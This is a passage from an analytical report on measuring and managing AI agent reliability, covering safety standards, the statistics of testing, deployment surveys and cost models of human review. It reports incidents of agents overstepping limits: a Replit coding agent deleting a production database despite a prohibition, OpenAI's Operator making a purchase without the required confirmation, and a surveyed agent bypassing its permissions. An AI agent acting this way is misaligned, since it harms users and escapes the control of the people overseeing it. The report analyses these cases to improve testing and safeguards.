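| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. According to a manual from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, a system may fail dangerously at most once in 10 demands at SIL 1 and once in 10,000 at SIL 4.

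Failures per demand and failures per unit of time are not interchangeable. A shutdown valve that fails on one demand in 10,000 and is needed once a year fails about once in 10,000 years. An agent with the same failure rate that handles 10,000 tasks a day fails once a day on average. A failure rate per demand is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows how often the demand arises.

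In the IEC's standard, 10⁻⁵ is the lowest failure probability anyone may claim for a single system that is rarely needed. The IEC chose this limit because it thought relatively complex systems could do no better at the time. Writers sometimes misquote the strictest level, SIL 4. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the limit as 10⁻⁶, and Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵.

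The levels apply to the part of a system that prevents harm, which is often much simpler than the rest. HSE recommends simple protective measures over complex ones, and says they should be sufficiently independent of the system they guard. The hotel could follow this advice by capping refunds at $200 with a few lines of ordinary code in its payment system. This code would be much easier to test than the agent, though it would not prevent wrong refunds within the limit. An instruction in the agent's prompt to refund no more than $200 would not be independent, because the agent that makes the mistake would also be enforcing the limit.

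### Aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) links severity and probability explicitly. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for failures of systems on large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | around 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | around 10⁻⁵ or less |
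| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | around 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | around 10⁻⁹ or less |

Failures with no effect on safety have no limit at all.

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident statistics. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, assuming they caused a tenth of all accidents. The target for these systems was less than one accident per 10 million hours. British regulators working on Concorde found it impractical to add up every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that target. The limit for each type of catastrophic failure is therefore one in a billion flight hours.

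The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure won't be catastrophic. A calculation that puts a failure's probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Designers also have to check whether backup systems could fail together, for example because they share a design error.

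For an AI agent, the single-failure rule would mean that no single wrong command should be able to destroy the reservation database, even if the agent has never issued such a command. The hotel could meet it by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

### Error budgets

Online services use a looser system, the error budget, which accepts a certain number of failures in advance. Google's engineers popularised the idea. The budget is the gap between a service's target and 100%, so a service that receives 10,000 requests a day and aims to answer 99.9% of them correctly has a budget of 300 failures per 30-day month. Its developers can release new features until the budget is used up, and then they work on reliability instead.

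A single error budget suits failures like a web page that doesn't load, since the user can try again. A hotel with a booking agent would need a separate budget for each kind of error. Each month, it might allow 300 badly worded replies, ten wrong dates and no payments to the wrong person. If the agent exceeded any of these budgets, staff would take over that kind of request until someone found the cause.

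A monthly budget can't prevent the failures that use it up. It works only where the damage from a bad month is tolerable.

### What it costs to prove a success rate

If an agent completes n attempts without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An agent with failure rate q has a probability of (1 − q)^n of having no failures in n attempts. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

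| Success rate to prove | Attempts needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

A single failure raises the number of attempts needed to show 99.9% reliability from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If an employee takes five minutes to check each result, checking 3,000 attempts takes 250 hours.

An agent that only just meets the threshold, with a true success rate of 99.9%, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 2,995 attempts without a failure. An agent with a true success rate of 99.99% has a 74% chance. So a developer who wants a good chance of proving 99.9% this way needs an agent that fails about a tenth as often as the threshold allows.

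The grading has to be at least as reliable as the agent. If the test wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, even a perfect agent has practically no chance of passing 3,000 times in a row. If the test accepts wrong results, a run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than the formula suggests. The flawed coding benchmarks described earlier could not support a claim of 99% reliability, let alone 99.9%.

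Proving that a system meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take too much testing. They found no way to avoid this testing by using models that extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix bugs. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

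Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The standards address systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, by regulating how engineers build software. The IEC acknowledges that no one can generally put a probability on these failures, but it lets a manufacturer treat the numerical target as met if the manufacturer has followed all the standard's requirements. The FAA likewise relies on controlled development and on checks of each requirement when systems are too complex for conventional analysis. This approach seems hard to apply to a language model,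 which gets most of its behavior from training data instead of written requirements. A developer of agents therefore has to depend more on testing, the most expensive source of evidence.

### What driverless cars have shown

The same problem applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, as the trade-press article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. This follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles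 per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If deaths do occur, more test miles are needed. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving safety could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, so test driving alone could not do it before the cars went on sale.

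The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND argument under that assumption. A software update or a move to a city with snow breaks it. Agents change even more often. A hotel that completes 3,000 attempts without a failure using one model can't assume the result still holds when the supplier switches to the next.

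Companies put driverless cars on the road in limited areas before they had this proof, and collected data as they went. In 2025, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo published crash data for 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo was evaluating its own cars, and the result depends on how the researchers estimated the human crash rate, but the difference is large.

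The data provide much less evidence about deaths alone. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would lead to 0.6 deaths on average, so cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo's researchers could reach a conclusion because they also counted less severe outcomes, which are more common.

A hotel could similarly count the refunds its payment system blocked, instead of waiting for a ruinous one to get through. The count helps only if the frequent failures have the same causes as the rare ones. For example, a car that rarely has minor collisions may still have a fault that appears only in heavy fog.

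### How a higher bar shortens tasks

An agent may be reliable enough for short tasks but not for long ones. METR's time horizons show how much the required success rate matters. The 50% horizon, described earlier, comes from a curve METR fits to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

These were METR's estimates for two models from late 2025:

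| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the time horizon by a factor of five for the OpenAI model and almost eleven for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reversed their order, although the five-minute gap at 80% is too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.5 had the flatter curve because it did comparatively well on long tasks.

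METR warned from the start that its estimates were uncertain, and it has since revised both its tasks and its estimates. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR prefers the 50% figure because it depends least on which tasks are in the set. A horizon measures how long tasks would take a person, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so a 27-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for 27 minutes.

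Many uses require a success rate far above 80%. Extending METR's curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are extrapolations, and they mainly show that the curves are not informative at this level. If 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores only 98%, so its 99% horizon would be zero. To find out whether an agent completes a task 99% of the time, a developer has to test it on that task hundreds of times.

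### Fixed thresholds or comparison with people

Some researchers want agents to meet a fixed reliability threshold before they work alone. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to a US government center by the researchers behind the reliability study, predicts that unattended work in critical areas will require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. It says an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. The researchers said in March 2026 that no agent came close to the 99.9% to 99.999% range. They also doubted that steady progress would reach it within a few years, because the last percentage points are the hardest to gain.

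Researchers at Princeton University propose different reliability standards for different uses. They say a chatbot that handles financial transactions should meet a higher standard than a research assistant used inside a company. They also recommend regular retesting and ways to roll back an agent's actions.

The opposing view is that an agent should only have to do better than the people who now do the work. People often fall short of the proposed thresholds. When a plant's safety depends on an operator responding to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail to respond correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. In METR's review of software patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a 90% threshold would have excluded the human contributors too.

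Waiting for near-perfection can also do harm, as Kalra later argued for driverless cars in a 2017 RAND report with David Groves. In their models, allowing the cars on the road once they were moderately safer than human drivers saved more lives over time than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

The break-even formula can include this comparison. Suppose staff succeed at a rate h and cost H per task. Ignoring the agent's running costs, the agent is the better choice if:

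p > h − H / (B + C)

If a correct booking change is worth $20 to a hotel, a wrong one costs $180, and staff get 98% right at $6 per request, an agent has to succeed more than 95% of the time to be worth using instead. This is stricter than the 90% break-even threshold because the agent would replace staff whose work already produces a net gain. The agent's lower cost matters less as the stakes rise. For a payment where the value of a correct result and the cost of a wrong one add up to $10,000, the agent can be at most 0.06 percentage points less accurate than the staff.

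Comparing average success rates can still mislead the hotel, because the agent might match the staff's rate but make worse mistakes. The hotel therefore has to compare error rates at each level of severity. Every copy of an agent may also misread the same rule in the same way, whereas staff make different mistakes from one another. The comparison also requires knowing how often staff are wrong, which few businesses have measured.

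For common mistakes that staff can reverse, comparing the agent with people seems the better test, because the hotel can measure both error rates within weeks and a fixed bar might keep the worse option in place. For rare and irreversible harm, the hotel can't measure either rate in a reasonable time, so it is better off following the FAA's example and limiting the damage any single failure can do.

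## Surveys and incident reports from deployed agents

Companies already use agents that nobody has shown to be 99.9% reliable. They cope mostly by limiting what the agents can do and having people approve the work.

The most detailed survey so far is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 306 responses from people who build agents and interviews with the teams behind 20 systems, all collected between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most figures come from 30 to 60 systems.

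### How far agents go alone

Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% could take at most ten steps before needing input from their user, and 47% could take at most four. With sampling error alone, the 68% could be anywhere from 56% to 79%.

The 68% figure comes from a question about how many steps can run "until user input is required". That input may be an ordinary reply rather than a check of the agent's work, though people often quote the figure as if someone checked every ten steps. For example, a hotel agent that finds a booking, reads the change policy and then asks the guest for the new dates has taken about three steps, and nobody has checked anything. The figure shows that most deployed agents work in short stretches, but not how often a person corrects them.

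Pan and colleagues found that agents were allowed to run for longer when the sample included prototypes and research systems. They think teams tighten the limits when they deploy an agent. Another possible explanation is that loosely controlled agents are never deployed.

In 16 of the 20 systems described in the interviews, the agent must also follow a workflow that people laid out in advance. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order.

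Six teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a repair, which engineers carry out. Three teams use sandboxes. One of these teams has its agent update old code in a copy of the system, and the changes go live only after software has checked them. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but reports that the agent can bypass them when tools and documents have conflicting settings.

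None of this makes an agent more consistent. It makes failures cheaper, which lowers the success rate the agent needs.

### How teams check the work

Of the 31 systems with an answer about quality checks, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method.

Pan and colleagues summarise this by saying that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents ticked every method they used and didn't say which was primary. The human category also includes crowd workers' ratings and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the agent fail. Some of the 74% may therefore have nobody approving results in daily use.

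The interviews are better evidence of daily review. Several teams described people as the last check before anything happens. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also had human reviewers. In two of these systems, experts review the judge's low-confidence results and a random sample of its high-confidence ones. The random sample lets a team estimate the judge's false acceptance rate.

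Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing two versions of the agent with live users. These teams can give an agent the same request 20 times, but they have no automatic way to count the successes. Building a test set can take months of expert work. The insurance team learns about some wrong decisions only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. Coding teams can check their agents' work more easily, by compiling the program and running its tests.

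This lack of checks also limits the use of best-of-k selection. In 66% of the systems, the agent could take minutes or longer to respond, which is enough time for several attempts, but most teams would have no good way to choose among them.

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in development, but their survey supports this only loosely. Of 29 respondents, 38% ranked "core technical performance" first, but that category also covers speed, computing costs and the ability to serve more users. Respondents also ranked the categories by importance rather than difficulty. The interviews support the claim better, since teams repeatedly described incomplete tests and more errors on complex tasks.

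The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents. All 20 interviewed teams had a system in use or in a pilot, and the main survey results leave out cancelled projects. If a hotel dropped its agent because one booking change in five went wrong, those results would not include it. The study therefore can't show how many projects fail because of poor reliability. It also can't show that fixed workflows and human approval help projects succeed, because the abandoned projects may have used them too.

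### Interventions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that develop agents can see how often users step in. The figures below come from those companies and cover their own products, and outsiders can't check the underlying records.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and other companies' agents that run on its models. New Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

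Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't failed. In 32% of interruptions, the user was adding technical context or correcting something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

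Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions alone could mean that the staff had become less careful. The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved, although the staff may also have learned to give better instructions.

Anthropic examined about a million tool calls made by agents that other companies had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgments from individual calls, so it could have missed a reviewer later in the process. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action can also be much higher than 0.8%. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible,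 a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), even though an agent has more chances to go wrong on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents that the company's own researchers use. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

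This figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it isn't a failure rate. If agents completed 80% of attempted tasks with people available to help, they would have completed fewer than 40% without anyone stepping in. Their single-attempt reliability could be higher than that, because some of the tasks where people stepped in might have succeeded without help. To measure it, OpenAI would have to run similar tasks with no one allowed to intervene.

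OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the others, the published success rates are too high. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its researchers use agents that still need help, which works partly because they can restart a failed experiment or discard bad code.

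### More agents, flat earnings

If unreliable agents need so much supervision, they may add little to a company's profits. A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), seems consistent with this. In the survey, 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Across companies of all sizes, 37% said AI had contributed to earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

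But the two results measure different things. The question about earnings covered all companies and all uses of AI, including chatbots. Respondents from large companies made up 36% of the sample, so a 13-point rise among them is less than five points overall. Even if AI had begun to raise earnings at all of these additional companies, the overall share reporting an effect on earnings would have risen only from 37% to about 42%, and by less if some of them already reported one. Growth in an existing benefit also wouldn't change the result, because a company whose gain doubles still counts once.

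Other causes are possible. About 20% of respondents said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI. Most companies had not reorganised their work around AI. Nearly three quarters of the respondents with the largest gains said their companies had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. Earnings may also lag behind investment by a year or more.

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, who gave their own estimates of the effect on earnings. To test whether reliability was responsible, researchers would need to measure how often each company's agents fail and compare otherwise similar companies.

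*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the Princeton reliability study, offers the hypothesis that the gap between capability and reliability could be one reason agents have changed the economy only gradually. It also names human and organisational obstacles. I think reliability probably plays some part, given how much supervision the interviewed teams describe, but McKinsey's figures don't show how large a part.

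### Three failures in use

Incident reports show what can happen when a check is missing or doesn't work. Rabanser and colleagues briefly describe three cases and argue that systematic testing could have revealed each weakness before release. They made this judgment in hindsight, without running such tests on the products involved.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's entire production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. A repeated-run test would give the agent similar work on a copy of the database, with the same prohibition, and count the runs in which it deleted anything. The number of runs matters a great deal:

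| True rate of deletion | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3% |

Nobody outside Replit can tell which row applies. A test could also miss the problem if it left out whatever led the agent to delete the data. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend rewording the prohibition and varying the task as well as repeating it. Read-only access, which six of the interviewed teams use, would have prevented the deletion at any of these rates.

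Earlier in 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought some through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI's safeguards required the user to confirm a purchase first.

Repeating this request would reveal the fault only if the grader checked whether the user had approved the purchase. A grader that checked only whether cheap eggs had been ordered to the right address would count every unapproved purchase as a success, and the agent could get a perfect pass^20. With the right check, repeated runs would also help the developer choose a fix. An agent that buys eggs in all 20 runs has probably misunderstood what "find" means, and the developer can work on that error. If it buys them in only one run, rewording the instructions may not be enough, and the payment system should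 refuse any purchase the user hasn't approved.

The third case is a chatbot that gives advice instead of taking actions. New York City launched it for business owners in October 2023, and ten journalists later asked it the same question. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it gave them different, incorrect answers. This was in effect a ten-run test, and if all ten answers were wrong, the chatbot's true success rate on that question was below about 26%, with 95% confidence.

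Rabanser and colleagues cite this case as an example of low outcome consistency. But their own measure would not detect it, because ten different wrong answers count as ten failures, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. Pass@1 would reveal the fault, as would comparing the content of the answers.

All three cases predate the 2026 models, and none can be used to estimate how often such failures happen. The Replit and Operator reports each describe one failure without giving the number of sessions that went well. News coverage also favours dramatic or amusing mistakes, so a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a thousand slightly wrong invoices.

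The unreported number of sessions can be very large. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. If one session in 100,000 ended with a deleted database, a sample of that size would contain about four such sessions. One deletion shows that an agent can do this kind of harm, but estimating the risk would require a company to publish every known incident of that kind and the number of sessions in which it could have occurred.

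## Cost models of human review

A hotel employee needs two hours to prepare a quote for a wedding party. An agent can draft one in minutes, but the employee then spends half an hour checking its rooms, dates and prices. If the draft is wrong, the employee discards it and prepares the quote alone.

Let h be the time a person needs to do the task alone, r the time to review one attempt, and p the agent's success rate. Ignoring computing costs, the average time per task is:

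r + (1 − p)h

Suppose a task takes an employee h = 120 minutes, reviewing an agent's draft takes r = 30 minutes, and the draft is right with probability p = 0.6. If the employee redoes the task whenever the draft is wrong, delegating takes an average of 30 + 0.4 × 120 = 78 minutes. Delegation saves time whenever r is less than ph, so here the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time. This threshold is low because a wrong draft wastes only the half hour of review, provided the employee notices that it's wrong.

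### Letting a person choose among several drafts

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time saves little with one draft, since the average is 114 minutes. The employee could instead ask for another draft after rejecting the first. If the employee reads up to k drafts, one at a time, and stops at the first good one, the average time is:

r × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p + (1 − p)^k × h

The first term is the time spent reading drafts, and the second is the time spent preparing the quote unaided when all k drafts fail. The total is 110 minutes for two drafts and 107 for three, and it approaches r/p, or 100 minutes, as k grows.

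These figures assume that the second draft is as likely to succeed as the first. If some quotes are harder than others, a failed draft suggests a hard one. The beta distributions introduced earlier show how much this matters. All three agents below succeed 30% of the time on the first draft:

| Drafts allowed | Every quote equally hard | Difficulty varies somewhat: Beta(3, 7) | Difficulty varies a lot: Beta(0.6, 1.4) |
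|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 min | 114 min | 114 min |
| 2 | 110 min | 112 min | 118 min |
| 3 | 107 min | 112 min | 125 min |
| No limit | 100 min | 135 min | grows without limit |

Another draft is worth reading only if its chance of success is above 25%. In the last column, one failure lowers that chance from 30% to 20%, so the employee should stop after the first draft. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes an extreme case in which, if one search by the agent fails, only a person can resolve the task and further searches are worthless.

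The order of work also matters. An employee who reads all three drafts before choosing one spends 131 minutes on average, longer than with no agent, even if every quote is equally hard.

Automatic checks help much more than extra reading. Suppose software screens up to five drafts with a check as accurate as the hotel's pass/fail check, and the employee reads only the first draft that passes. The average time drops to 63 minutes, because the employee no longer reads most of the bad drafts.

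### Errors that reviewers miss

At p = 0.6, 40 of every 100 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of them accepts eight wrong drafts along with the 60 correct ones, so 12% of the accepted drafts are wrong. If the employee redoes the other 32 correctly, 8% of the quotes sent to guests are wrong. Each missed error also saves the employee a two-hour redo, which cuts the average time from 78 minutes to 68, so a hotel that measured only time would wrongly conclude that the process had improved.

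In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes judging such trade-offs by a break-even cost, the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. Here the agent saves 52 minutes and adds 0.08 errors per quote, so it saves time overall only if a wrong quote takes less than about 11 hours to correct.

Lijo also models how long a person should spend checking. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. An error takes R minutes to deal with if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it goes out. To minimise total time, the reviewer should keep checking until the share of drafts that go out with an error falls to κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that share is 0.85%.

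This limit doesn't depend on the agent's success rate. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and if 1% are wrong, it is under a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts are still wrong after checking. A better agent therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the limit, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

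In this model, trusting the agent too much raises the total cost. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, but the reviewer thinks only 1% are. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra missed errors raise the total cost by about 34 minutes. The constant error rate depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it disappears with other curves. Under those curves too, overtrust never reduced the number of errors that went out.

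Employees may also skip checks deliberately, because they do the checking while their employer bears most of the loss from missed errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's best choice switches abruptly as skill at finding errors changes, so two people with almost the same skill may choose differently. A better agent can lower the quality of some workers' output by making unchecked delegation more attractive.

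### Reviewing everything, a sample or the riskiest work

As agents improve, checking every result becomes harder to justify. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for a single result. Review has the lower expected cost if the chance that the result is correct is below:

1 − e − v/L

Review is worthwhile when a result's chance of being correct is below 1 − v/L − e, where v is the cost of a review, L is the loss from an error, and e is the chance that the result is still wrong after review. If a hotel spends 30 minutes reviewing a quote, loses 600 minutes to a wrong one, and 2% of reviewed quotes are still wrong, it should review any quote with less than a 93% chance of being correct.

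Suppose the agent now drafts 1,000 quotes, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers still catch 80% of the wrong drafts they read and spend two hours redoing each one they catch. A risk score flags 200 drafts, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones.

| What staff review | Staff hours | Wrong quotes sent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| A random fifth | 132 | 84 |
| The flagged fifth | 212 | 44 |
| Everything | 660 | 20 |

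Reviewing only the flagged drafts minimizes the total time spent on review and lost to errors if a wrong quote loses between about four and 19 hours. Below that range, the total is lowest with no review, and above it, with full review. Random review never gives the lowest total, because it prevents no more errors per hour than full review does. Its purpose is to measure how many errors the risk score misses.

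*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that when actions carry equal risks, people should review either all of them or none. But partial review can be best when unreviewed errors cause further errors in later actions. In its worked example, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions if the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and more than nine tenths if the harm is 80% of that cost.

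A fixed risk score can become outdated when the agent or its tasks change. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining risk-triggered and random review. An auditor checks every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. Each error found in the random checks raises the threshold, and each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the target is to miss 10% of errors and the random share is 5%, each rise is 170 times as large as each fall. The rise must be this large because each error found by a 5% random check represents about 20 errors among the unflagged decisions, most of which are never checked.

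Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors that escape review approaches the target even if the confidence scores are poor. Random review would have to cover 90% of decisions to meet that target. In tests on safety screening, interview coding and data labelling, their methods needed fewer reviews than random review would and mostly came close to the target.

However, the guarantee becomes useful only after many errors. With 5% spot checks and a typical step size of 0.05 for adjusting the threshold, the bound on the deviation from the target is 40 divided by the number of errors so far. After 100 errors, the bound is 40 percentage points, and it takes 4,000 errors to reach one point. The method also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch only 80%, then 28% of all errors get through instead of 10%.

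*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how imperfect reviewers affect a system that combines AI flags with ordinary review to check US food benefits. With AI flags alone, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors, depending on how many errors the AI detected. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to between 25 and 27. The combined system handled errors the AI missed better than flagged errors that staff failed to correct, because flagged cases got no second review.

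### OpenAI's GDPval estimate

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, such as legal, financial and engineering tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used it to estimate what an expert saves by trying a model first. They applied the same delegate-review-redo model, with the model's own working time M added:

average time = M + r + (1 − w)h

The win rate w, which replaces p, is how often graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. Across the 220 analysed tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes ($361 in wages) to do a task (h) and 109 minutes ($86) to review a result (r). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the average time per task with the model is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. This makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

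| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5's cost savings were slightly larger, at 1.18 times with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries. GPT-4o slows the expert down because its win rate is below r/h (27%). With repeated tries, the expert takes more than twice as long as without the model.

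Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that frontier models could do office tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, counting only model time and usage fees. Almost all of that advantage disappears once the expert's time is included.

The estimated speedup of 1.12 may be too low, because the formula treats every result that doesn't win as worthless. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the losing work needed redoing, the speedup would be about 2.2. Lijo calculates that the speedup could be from 1.12 to 3.56, depending on how much work the failures need. Even with an instant and perfect model, the speedup couldn't exceed 3.7, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review.

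The estimate for repeated tries is probably too high in one respect, because it applies the average win rate to every task even though a failure suggests that the task is hard. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert can improve the instructions after a failure, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. They also acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They took the review time from graders comparing results, but an expert responsible for the work might check it for longer.

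A later *GDPval* poster, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that the top model matched or beat experts on roughly 74% of tasks. If the original times still applied and experts redid only the other 26%, trying the model once per task would give a speedup of about 1.85.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a hotel's sales staff have 160 hours a month to prepare wedding quotes. They can prepare 80 alone, or 123 with an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. Even if the agent never failed, checking every draft would limit them to 320. A faster or cheaper model wouldn't raise that limit, but cutting the review time from 30 minutes to 15 would double it.

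*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the work depends on experts' wages and experience, and on how long errors take to appear. A programmer sees a compiler error at once, but an investor may not discover a bad investment for years.

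A task is safe to automate in this model only if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage and someone can verify the result within the available budget. Catalini and colleagues predict that many more tasks will meet the first condition than the second. They expect companies to use expert review mainly where they must pay for failures, and to sample results or skip verification elsewhere. They also expect a shortage of future reviewers, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents take over.

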